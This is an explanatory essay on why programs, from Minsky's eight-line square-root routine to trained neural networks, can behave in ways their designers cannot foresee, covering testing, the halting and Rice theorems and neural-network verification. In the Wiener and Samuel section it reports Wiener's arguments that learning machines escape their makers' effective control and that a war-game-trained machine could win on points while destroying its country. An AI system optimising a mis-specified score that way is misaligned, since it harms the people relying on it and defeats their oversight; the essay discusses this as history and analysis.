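# Why a program's behaviour can outrun its designers' understanding, and what testing can tell them

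## Programs, specifications and behaviour

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions by hand. The makers of today's chatbots and image generators instead run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the results look good on examples. In both cases, the makers can read every instruction or number and may still not know what the program will do when somebody uses it. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the behaviour of general-purpose AI models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". People have made similar complaints about hand-written software since the 1960s.

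When people don't know how a program will behave, they usually test it. They run it, look at the result, and infer something about all the runs that nobody has looked at. How good that inference is depends on distinguishing what somebody wants from the program, what its text contains, and what it does.

### An eight-line program

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence, used a very short program to illustrate the simplest view of programming, in which a program is a sequence of clear-cut steps. As Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, sets it out, the program takes a number X and works towards its square root. His eight lines come down to this:

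1. Set R, the current guess, to 1.
2. Divide X by R, and make the average of R and that quotient the new R.
3. Set V to X − R², the amount by which the square of the guess still misses X.
4. If V is bigger than 0.001 in either direction, go back to step 2. Otherwise print V and stop.

For positive X, the averaging works because R and X/R lie on opposite sides of the root. Minsky credits the method to Newton. The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, which teaches the same method with the same tolerance of 0.001, credits it to Heron of Alexandria, in the first century CE.

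X is the program's input, the data that reaches it from outside. Its state is everything the machine holds at a given moment: the values of R and V, the other working numbers, and its place in the list. Its output is the one number it prints. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard set of definitions for engineers, separate the external state, which a user can perceive, from the internal state, which a user cannot. R is internal here. They describe a system's behaviour as a sequence of states, which is adequate for a single run. A program's full behaviour covers every run it could make, with every input and in all the circumstances it could meet, and even for eight lines that is far more runs than anyone could try.

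A specification is a statement of what a program is supposed to do, separate from the program itself. The textbook specifies the square root of x in the usual mathematical way, as the number y, zero or greater, for which y² = x. Anyone can use this definition to check a proposed answer, but it doesn't include a method for finding one. The program's eight lines provide that method.

A specification also has authority over the program. When the two disagree, people correct the program, whereas they would correct an ordinary description, such as a map that didn't match the coastline. The philosopher Raymond Turner calls this authority "correctness jurisdiction" (Angius, Primiero and Turner, *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). In practice people also revise specifications, when the artefact proves too expensive or physically impossible to build, or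 when the document never captured what the client wanted.

A test runs a program on a chosen input and judges the result. Software engineers call whatever supplies the judgement the test oracle. For square roots the oracle is simple, because it only has to square the answer and compare it with the input. The textbook's version returns 3.00009 for 9 and 11.7047 for 137. Most people would count both as passes, but they cover only two inputs.

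A tester who studies a system only through its inputs and outputs treats it as a black box. A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot follow its relevant workings, even with full access to its parts. Testers who are given a program's text no longer have to treat the program as a black box, but it may still be opaque to them.

### From the wish to the run

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six levels of a program: the intention (what somebody wants the program to do), the specification, the algorithm (the abstract procedure), the source code that a programmer writes, the machine code that other software translates it into, and the execution on physical hardware. Four levels are enough for most purposes: intention, specification, program and behaviour.

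The entry's example is a phone app for customers who want to stop receiving calls from call centres. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it at fixed intervals, and check each incoming call against it. If a call centre rents a new number between updates, its calls will get through even though the app meets its specification.

Under Avizienis and colleagues' definition of failure, a system can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call what people want from a system the "ideal specification" and distinguish it from the "design specification", as Analytics India Magazine reported. They call what the finished system does the "revealed specification". In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers,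 Alexander (2018) pointed out that a mismatch between the ideal and revealed specifications is not unique to machine learning, or even to software.

A program's behaviour can outrun its designers' understanding even without machine learning. Minsky's program, as it appears in the online text of his essay, has a gap at every link, and the arithmetic is short enough to check with a pocket calculator.

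| Input X | What happens | Final R | Printed V | True root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stops after 3 passes | 1.4142 | −0.000006 | 1.4142 |
| 0.0001 | stops after 5 passes | 0.0323 | −0.00094 | 0.01 |
| −2 | never stops | none | none | no real root |

With an input of 2, the program brings R to 1.4142, the square root, but its last instruction prints V, the leftover error, so the user sees −0.000006. Minsky wrote that the steps lead to "an acceptable value of R", so the program doesn't match its specification. A black-box tester would conclude that the whole program was broken, although seven of its eight lines are correct.

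The wrong letter may come from scanning rather than from Minsky. The online copy has other errors typical of scanning, such as "HON MANY" for "HOW MANY" and a zero in the middle of "BOY". The online version of *Form and Content in Computer Science* (Minsky, 1970) also has a note that its text came through optical character recognition and may contain misprints. The printed 1967 book may well have R.

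Taken literally, though, the line has a consequence that nobody would notice by reading the instructions one at a time. A little algebra shows that each pass turns the old V into −V²/(4R²), where R is the old guess. A square cannot be negative, so after any pass V is zero or below. We can therefore tell, without running the program as printed, that its answer will be between −0.001 and 0 whatever number it is given, rounding aside, if it gives one at all.

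The input 0.0001 causes a different problem. The root is 0.01, but R stops at 0.0323, more than three times too large. (The Source Academy edition gives the same figure for its own version.) R stops there because the square of 0.0323 is about 0.00104, which is within 0.001 of the input, as the stopping rule requires. If the specification is "a number whose square is within 0.001 of X", the program has met it, but the specification doesn't match what someone looking for a square root wants. The same run would show that the program is faulty if the specification were "within one per cent of the true root". Judging whether the program is faulty therefore requires a specification separate from the code. Minsky's essay specifies only an "approximation", which is reasonable for an illustration.

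With an input of −2, the program runs for ever. V equals −2 − R², and R² is never negative, so V stays at −2 or below and never comes within 0.001 of zero. R goes through −0.5, 1.75, 0.30, −3.14, −1.25 and 0.17 without settling. Each line of the program is clear, and none is an instruction to run for ever. The endless run results from the lines together, so this gap is at the last link, between the text of a program and its behaviour. The wish and the specification also contributed to it, since nobody decided what should happen to negative numbers. With an input of −1, R becomes exactly zero on the first pass, and the program tries to divide by it on the second.

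A machine may also fail to do what the program's text prescribes. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so for very large X, neighbouring values of R can have squares more than 0.001 apart. The guess may then never get close enough, and the textbook warns that the method may fail to stop, although it would stop with exact arithmetic. According to the Stanford entry, Alan Turing made a related distinction in 1950 between "errors of functioning", in which faulty machinery does not carry out the program, and "errors of conclusion", in which the machinery works but the task still goes wrong.

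### Predicting, explaining, changing

Understanding a program can mean being able to predict what it will do, to explain afterwards why it did something, or to change it so that it does what somebody wants. The last of these is most of what people mean by controlling a program. Someone who has one of these abilities may lack the others.

Someone who had typed a few dozen positive numbers into Minsky's program without seeing its text could predict the next output rather well, that it would be a tiny negative number or zero, but would have no idea why. A reader of the text can explain the 0.0323, because the guess roughly halves on each pass and the fifth pass happens to bring its square within 0.001 of the input. Few readers, though, would have predicted that figure without working through the five passes. For −2, anyone can predict with certainty that the run will not end without knowing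 what R will be on the thousandth pass.

The one-sentence explanation is better for leaving out nearly everything that went on in the machine, including the machine code and the voltages. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a neuroscientist who can record all the activity in a brain at any level of detail and intervene on it with limitless precision. Even then, productive explanations of intelligent behaviour often belong at a higher level of abstraction, according to a view that they credit with spurring cognitive science for 70 years. Complete access to the parts gives an investigator the material for an explanation, but someone still has to work out the explanation from it.

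Editing a program is easier than correcting its behaviour. Swapping V for R in the last line fixes the first fault. The obvious repair for the second is to tighten the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.000001. This works for an input of 0.0001, where the loop now runs nine passes and stops at 0.010001. But trouble with rounding now starts at smaller values of X than before, so the program may hang on inputs it used to handle. The Source Academy edition offers a better repair, in which the tolerance shrinks along with the guess. This version still fails on smaller inputs, which fewer people will try. With an input of 0.00000001, whose root is 0.0001, it stops at about 0.000148, nearly 50% too high.

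According to the Stanford entry, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers can make such changes well because they share a "theory" of the program, a body of knowledge about how it solves its problem, which they need not have written down formally. He considered this theory more fundamental than the documentation or the specification. For example, the program's text contains the tolerance, 0.001, but not the reason for it, so a person who edits the number without knowing the reason is guessing.

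### Programs that come out of training

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines machine learning as the part of artificial intelligence in which computers learn patterns and form associations from data. Its most prominent product is the neural network, which is named by loose analogy with brain cells but works by arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes numerical vectors (lists of numbers) going through matrix operations (large batches of multiplying and adding). Each unit in the network multiplies every number it receives by a multiplier called a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Thousands of units work side by side in a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The weights determine how the network responds to any input.

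Training, not a programmer, sets a network's weights, which start out more or less random. Suppose a single weight w should turn 3 into 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 3, which misses by 3. A common way to score the miss is to square it, which gives 9. Calculus shows that, at this point, the score falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in w. The training software therefore raises w by a small fraction of that rate, say a hundredth, to 1.18. The output becomes 3.54 and the score drops to about 6.05. Twenty such steps bring w to within 0.02 of 2, the right value. Training a large network means adjusting billions of weights at once in this way, over an enormous number of examples.

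A network could be trained to find square roots from pairs such as 4 and 2, or 9 and 3. With enough pairs, it would probably do well on numbers like the ones in the pairs. It would have no line containing 0.001 and no instruction to divide or average. Given −2, an ordinary layered network would return some number rather than hang, because it does the same fixed number of multiplications for every input. The examples would not have determined which number it returned.

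A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text. It takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training on a large amount of writing moves those probabilities closer to what people wrote. Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of answers.

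The surrounding software generates text by repeatedly picking a next word, adding it to the text and running the network again. It usually picks at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent after some prompt, the answer will start with the third word about one time in ten. That word then becomes part of the input, so everything after it may be different. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next, even if the network's weights haven't changed.

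An AI agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. The software around the model treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program. It carries out the commands and adds the results to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The agent's inputs therefore include whatever it comes across, such as web pages and error messages, and what it comes across depends partly on its earlier actions.

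In a trained system, people write the code that multiplies and adds, the training procedure and the score by hand, and they could explain every line. The stopping rule in Minsky's program is also on a line that a reader can point to, and an engineer who dislikes 0.001 can change it there. In a network, the corresponding rule that determines a particular answer, if there is one, is spread over the weights, and no person chose any of them for a reason. The specification is harder to locate too. Developers have examples and a score in place of a statement of what the system should do on inputs unlike the examples.

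Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that trusting conventional software in a critical system requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A machine-learning system's behaviour, they write, is "developed experimentally" over a limited set of training examples, so its inner workings are too opaque for that kind of understanding. This contrast may slightly overstate how well people understand conventional software. Eight lines are easy to follow, but Minsky argued later in the same essay that programmers who keep patching a large program lose track of it too.

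## Does a machine do only what its designer told it to do?

People often answer worries about unpredictable software by saying that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do. Minsky opened the essay that contains the square-root program by calling this belief popular, widespread and false. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The program fixes every step that the machine takes.
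2. The designer wrote the program.
3. The designer therefore put in everything that comes out.
4. The designer therefore knows, or can readily find out, what will come out.

Many people assume that because a designer put everything into a machine, the designer must also know what it will do. Some also conclude that the designer can step in at any moment and change what it is doing.

The claim about steps is nearly right, though faulty hardware and chance are exceptions. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes computers with an instruction to throw a die and store the result. It adds that an observer could not normally tell such a machine from one that based its choices on the digits of π. The steps also depend on the input, which the user chooses. The eight-line program does one thing with 2 and another with −2. But for a given input, on working hardware and without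 random choices, the program's text determines every step. It does not follow that whoever wrote the program knows what those steps will be.

### Lovelace's sentence and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the argument in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

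The same note lays out step by step how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Lovelace had told Babbage in a letter that she wanted an example of something the engine could work out without a person having worked it out first. She evidently thought a person could know how to order the engine to do a calculation without knowing the result; otherwise there would be little reason to build it.

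Later writers usually repeat Ada Lovelace's remark in a stronger form, that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her sentence doesn't contain the word "only". He also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who thought she was describing the machines of her time, not ruling out a machine that could learn.

Turing then considered a version of the objection that he could answer directly, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him frequently. He would assume that the voltages at two points in a circuit should be equal, forget that this was only an assumption, and then be surprised by the result of his experiment. He admitted that this was careless.

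Turing's more important reply concerns a mistake that he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to make. They assume that a mind that takes in a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He called this assumption useful in many circumstances, but false. People who forget that it is false come to think there is no value in merely working out consequences.

A puzzle from later in Turing's paper, where he uses it for another purpose, shows that it is false to assume we see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we know it. The puzzle is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who understands the question has all the facts needed to answer it, yet most people need a minute to check the seven square numbers in that range and settle on 81. The consequences of a program can be much harder to see because a computer has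 far more possible states than seven. Turing put the number for the Manchester computer, on which he worked, at about 10 to the power of 50,000.

Turing accepted that such a machine is predictable in principle. He wrote that one can predict what it will do from a complete table of its states and how each leads to the next, and that another computer could do this if it were fast enough. He agreed that the program fixes the steps, but he rejected the idea that the designer already has the results in mind.

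### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel argued about the same question in the journal *Science*, this time over programs that learned. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he rejected "in its entirety" the assumption that machines cannot be original (Wiener, 1960). He noted that people usually said nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and often concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

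Wiener conceded that people might not be able, even in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they would never come to understand. But understanding it might take them as long as the machine took to do its work, or years, or generations. A machine that works faster than people think may finish its task long before anyone can criticise its methods. Wiener compared the owners of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about his body's position. Similarly, people might have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it.

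His evidence came from checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility (freedom to move), each multiplied by a weight, and picks the move with the highest score. Suppose one move wins a piece but loses two units of mobility, and another wins no piece but gains three units. If a piece has a weight of 4 and a unit of mobility has a weight of 1, the moves score 2 and 3, and the program picks the second. If the weight of a piece is 6 instead, they score 4 and 3, and it picks the first.

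In a learning program, the computer stops playing from time to time and searches the record of past games for the weights that best fit the games won rather than those lost or drawn, then plays on with the new weights. If this raises the value of a piece from 4 to 6, the program's play changes, although nobody typed in the 6 or chose the capture. Turing had anticipated the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if its program fixes them. Here, a fixed procedure changes the weights.

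Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs of this kind became markedly better than their programmers, and concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This shows that a programmer can write down a method for finding good moves and be unable to find those moves himself. It doesn't prove that the programs were strong, since a programmer need not be a good player. Wiener also reported that they were clumsy in the end game, mostly because they used the same strategy at every stage, a weakness that came directly from their design.

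Samuel had written the best-known of these programs. In his reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence more fully, including the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel added that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down.

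The word "subsidiary" matters because, for Samuel, a programmer who puts in the rules has also put in whatever they lead to. In this sense, he had put the learned weights into his checkers program without choosing any of them. He took the same view more than 20 years later in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), which called computers "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them to learn and told them how. The people Wiener was criticising made a stronger claim, that a machine's output contains nothing its maker would not recognise.

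In Samuel's sense, the slogan is true almost by definition of any program that follows fixed rules, so it is not evidence that the programmer foresaw anything. It also applies less easily to programs that learn. Wiener pointed out that a game-playing machine can learn from a record that includes games played by opponents and strangers, so part of its input did not come from the programmer.

Samuel's working habits support this reading. In the 1983 talk he recalled that IBM's test crews let him use their computers from eleven at night until seven in the morning, and that he once kept four machines running for most of the night on learning experiments. He would not have needed the machine time if he had already known how the experiments would come out. He also thought programs could surpass the people who wrote them, and quoted a 1962 paper of his in which he had expected programs to outperform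 people in most forms of mental activity, once people were clever enough to write such programs.

Wiener and Samuel did contradict each other about originality and danger. Wiener found originality in the programs' unforeseen tactics, while Samuel's slogan rules it out. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He complained that people who shared those views were blaming the computer for "man's failings".

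Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that he and Samuel were largely addressing different questions. The owner has the factory programmed for maximum productivity, and a mountain of bottles that nobody will buy bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Samuel could correctly say that the machinery carried out the owner's instruction and that the failing was the owner's. But assigning blame doesn't help the owner find out in time, which was Wiener's concern. Wiener had the stronger argument about what designers know about their machines and when they know it, and Samuel's reply hardly addresses it. Samuel was more convincing in denying that a machine needs magic or a will of its own to produce such results, but the bottle factory requires neither.

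### Patches and many authors

Wiener and Samuel both wrote as though each program had a programmer. Minsky doubted this, and he also doubted that a programmer, if there was one, could follow what the program was doing. He compared a large program to a collection of little law courts rather than a list of steps. The rest of the program consults these courts when it meets an ambiguity or a contradiction, and the courts can call on one another. The programmer has written the principles that each court applies, but may have only a sketchy idea of when the program will call on it.

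Minsky illustrates how such programs grow with PILOT, a system Warren Teitelman built at MIT in 1966. It let a programmer add "advice" to a running project without looking up how the existing parts worked. Someone could add advice that made the part that measured progress reject certain moves, without knowing what other advice already affected that part. In some situations, other advice might stop the program from using the progress measure. If the program then went wrong, the programmer could either study all of it and repair the fault properly, or guess at the cause and add more advice.

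The second option is quicker, so patches pile up. After enough of them, Minsky wrote, the programmer can no longer predict what will happen and "begins to hope instead of know". Even twenty patches, each of which may or may not apply in a given situation, allow just over a million combinations, and a person can understand every patch separately without having thought about more than a handful of the combinations.

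He expected matters to get worse when several people could work on one program from different consoles, each trying it on different examples and adding advice independently. The program might improve without anyone understanding all of it, or it might deteriorate until nobody could fix it. He therefore answered the saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to do by objecting that "There isn't any one programmer". This removes the second premise of the argument, because no author put in the combination of lines, even though each line may have an author.

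Minsky mentioned this in an essay that mainly celebrates how flexible programming can be. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, took it as a warning. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he drew on Wiener and Minsky and argued that what Wiener had feared had already happened. Teams had built large computer systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used the results. Nobody could then tell what rules such a system used to reach its decisions. People could add to the system but not safely change it much, because a substantial alteration might stop it working for good.

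Weizenbaum's point also makes it hard to say which person Samuel's phrase "man's failings" refers to. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), who cite both sides of the 1960 exchange, use the term "distributed agency" for effects that come from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. They favour theories that hold everyone in such a network responsible for an outcome, whether or not they intended it or could control it. On this view, a designer can be responsible for a result they did not build into the machine.

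### Where surprises come from

Turing's surprise about the voltages is the least troubling kind, because he had the facts and a method but rushed. Anyone who skims the printed version of the square-root program and assumes that its last line prints the root makes the same kind of mistake, and can correct it by reading more carefully.

Even careful people can miss a result that follows from the rules if nobody has worked it out. A well-known example is "move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in a game of Go. The law professor Sylvie Delacroix discusses it in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021). The rules of Go allowed the move, and Go experts had known those rules all their lives, but none of them had anticipated its value. Delacroix puts the game's search space at roughly 10 to the power of 170, and a second look at the rules would not have shown the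 experts what they had missed.

Delacroix aims to defend Lovelace. She argues that Turing changed the subject when he turned Lovelace's remark about originating things into one about surprising people. In her view, truly originating something requires the ability to interpret what a society expects and to challenge it while remaining intelligible, and she doubts that learning machines have this ability. She may well be right about originality, but a mechanical consequence can be just as hard for a designer to foresee as an original move.

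Other surprises come from cases that the specification never covered. Teitelman's system was working on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals eat the missionaries wherever they outnumber them. An obvious rule forbids any position with more cannibals than missionaries on a bank. But Teitelman noticed that three cannibals on a bank with no missionaries also outnumber them, and nobody gets eaten. Someone who wrote the rule without thinking of this case would forbid a safe position.

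Teitelman's version of the rule requires equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank, but only when there are missionaries on both banks. This is correct, because with three of each, a surplus of missionaries on one bank means a surplus of cannibals on the other. Minsky's plain-English summary leaves out the condition and rejects all unequal numbers. Taken literally, that would make the puzzle impossible, because the only legal first crossing would be one missionary with one cannibal, and the only legal second crossing would bring both back.

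A programmer could follow every step of a program with the faulty rule and predict exactly how it would fail. The prediction alone wouldn't show that the rule was wrong, because that depends on what people want from the puzzle. Wiener's most serious example has the same form. He imagined a military machine that learns from war games because nobody could give it enough experience of real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction. More calculation would not correct the scoring. Somebody has to notice what the rules leave out, and people often notice it by running the program.

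### Is surprise only the observer's ignorance?

A critic can reply that all these surprises are facts about people rather than machines, because a better-informed observer would have expected everything the program did. Turing foresaw the complaint that his surprises reflected "no credit on the machine". He answered only that finding a person or a book surprising takes as much of a creative mental act, and declined to pursue the argument further.

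When a program surprises its designers, it shows that they did not fully understand it. The critic is right that surprise cannot prove that a machine has originality or a will. Surprise is also a poor measure of how hard a program is to predict, because careless observers are surprised constantly and someone who expects nothing is never surprised.

Ignorance of what a program will do is also easier to remedy in some cases than in others. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. An outsider could remedy this ignorance by asking Turing for the program. Samuel had written his checkers program himself, yet he still had to run the learning experiments to see what they would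 produce. To understand Minsky's patched program, each contributor would have to learn what all the others knew, and some of them might have left.

A fairer test than surprise, then, is whether anyone with the program's full text could have worked out the result soon enough to act on it. Mathematicians have proved that there is no general method for answering some questions about programs. Even where a method exists, Wiener's complaint about delay applies. A person checking one step per second would need nearly 32 years to follow one second of work by a computer that carries out a billion simple steps per second.

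People don't always have to follow the steps, though. A little algebra was enough to set limits on every answer the printed square-root program can give. Where somebody has found a shortcut like this, the designer can know the answer before the machine starts. Wiener's delay applies to the rest of a program's behaviour, where the only known way to get the answer is to carry out every step.

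## What can be known about a program without running it

The square-root program hangs on some inputs and not on others, and a programmer might want warning of this. But no tool can read the text of a program, together with an input, and correctly report in every case whether the program would eventually stop. Mathematicians call this result the halting theorem, and the argument for it goes back to a paper Turing wrote in 1936.

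### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

The proof supposes that the tool exists and then builds a program that defeats it.

1. Call the tool H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes, and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, C, whose input is the text of a program p. C asks H what p does when p's input is its own text. If H reports "stops", C goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs for ever", C stops at once.
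3. Run C on the text of C. If H reports that C stops on this input, C loops for ever. If H reports that C runs for ever, C stops. H is wrong either way, so H is not the tool that step 1 supposed.

A program can take its own text as input. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, often translate their own source.

In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else that programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Every such property is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. (Properties of the text, such as whether it contains the word "if", are easy to check, and the theorem doesn't cover them.)

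Rice's theorem follows from the halting theorem in a few lines. Suppose a tool D could detect whether any program has the property "prints 101 for at least one input". To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a program Q that runs p on x, discards its output, and then prints 101. Q has the property if p stops, and lacks it if p never stops, because Q then never reaches the step that prints 101. Running D on Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

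The same construction works for other properties. If we replace "print 101" with any program that has the property, Q will have the property exactly when p stops, provided that a program that never answers lacks it. If a program that never answers has the property, as with "never prints a password", we can apply the argument to the opposite property, since a tool that detects one also detects the other.

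### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about a single method that has to be right about every program, so they don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Minsky's program, for example, can be analysed with algebra. When X is positive, R is never below the true root after the first pass, and each later pass cuts the excess by more than half, so with exact arithmetic the loop must end. When X is below −0.001, the program never prints an answer.

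The theorems also allow a tool that doesn't settle every case. It may answer "don't know", or reject every program that it can't show to be safe, including some that are. Many checks built into compilers work like this, and when one occasionally rejects a safe program, programmers put up with it and rewrite the code.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, whereas real computers are finite. A machine with finitely many states and no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. An observer with enough time and storage could always find out which, but even Turing's Manchester computer had far too many states for this to work in practice. This is one reason why undecidability alone doesn't settle whether people can control an AI system. The theorems don't strictly apply to physical machines, for which the obstacle is the amount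 of work required.

### Small neural networks are already hard

An ordinary layered neural network always stops, but questions about its behaviour can still be hard to answer. A network that takes five numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has about 10^48 possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, so anyone who wants to know how the network behaves on every input has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

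Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks of ReLUs, units that output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. They proved that even simple questions about these networks are NP-complete, such as whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

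Encoding a logic puzzle in a network shows why. The puzzle, a standard NP-complete problem, is to choose "true" or "false" for a number of statements so as to meet a long list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three is true". Each statement becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) gives 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. To exclude in-between values, the network also computes a − max(0, 2a − 1) for each input, which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Each "max" is a ReLU. One output adds up the first formula over all the conditions, and another adds up the second over all the inputs. A quick way to find out whether any set of inputs makes the first output equal the number of conditions and the second equal zero would also be a quick way to solve the puzzle.

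The main practical difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it, and once it is settled which ReLUs do which, the rest is routine linear algebra. But 300 ReLUs have about 10 to the power of 90 combinations. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), this is one reason why earlier solvers did not scale to large networks. The Reluplex algorithm delays the choice. It treats the numbers entering and leaving a ReLU as separate quantities, lets them temporarily break the ReLU's rule, corrects the violations, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. In the worst case it still has to work through every combination.

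Katz and colleagues tested the method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A typical property was that a particular score stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is far away and much slower. They reported that these networks were ten times larger than any that earlier techniques could analyse. Nine years later, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to networks for images, still cites the ACAS Xu result as evidence that the method has potential for real networks.

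Other tools go further by calculating bounds instead of exact answers. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the network changes its decision only when this number falls below 1, no input in the region can change it. The bounds get looser from layer to layer because the method doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, it would calculate that x − x, which is always 0, lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the bounds become too loose to settle the question, the tool has to divide the region into smaller pieces or report that the result is inconclusive.

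Refinements of this idea have let entrants in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, handle image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no change to a particular picture, up to a small stated size, alters its label. A proof covers an enormous number of altered pictures, but all are near copies of the original, and each new picture needs its own proof. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and include operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Nobody has published a proof that a large language model never gives a certain kind of advice.

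### Is there always a shortcut?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome much faster than running it. He has argued since the 1980s that such processes are common both in nature and among very simple programs.

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first of the time hierarchy theorems, which show that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. The proof resembles that of the halting theorem, with a time limit added. If a tool could always report, in far fewer than t steps, whether a program will stop within t steps, then someone could write a program that runs the tool on itself and does the opposite of what the tool predicts. The program would run past step t if the tool predicted that it would stop in time, and stop immediately if the tool predicted that it wouldn't. The tool would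 be wrong in either case, so no tool can answer this question for all programs much faster than by running them.

But this theorem, too, is about a single tool for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular natural process is irreducible. Proving that the weather or a particular simple program is irreducible would require ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians find such proofs extremely difficult, and they still haven't settled, for example, whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Wolfram's broader claim remains a conjecture.

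Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986, is a good test of what can be known about a program without running it. The ant starts on an endless grid of white squares. On a white square it turns right, and on a black square it turns left. Either way, it flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. The pattern is fairly symmetrical for a few hundred steps, then becomes irregular. After about 10,000 steps, the ant starts to repeat a sequence of 104 steps for ever. Each repetition carries it two squares diagonally, leaving a regular track called a highway.

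The ant's full rules fit into two sentences, but people discovered the highway by running it. For the first 10,000 steps, nobody knows a much better way to find out where the ant will be. After that, the ant repeats the same sequence of moves, so its position can be calculated directly. At step one billion, it will be about 19 million squares from its start both horizontally and vertically. The highway has appeared from every starting pattern people have tried, but whether it appears from every pattern with a finite number of black squares is still an open question.

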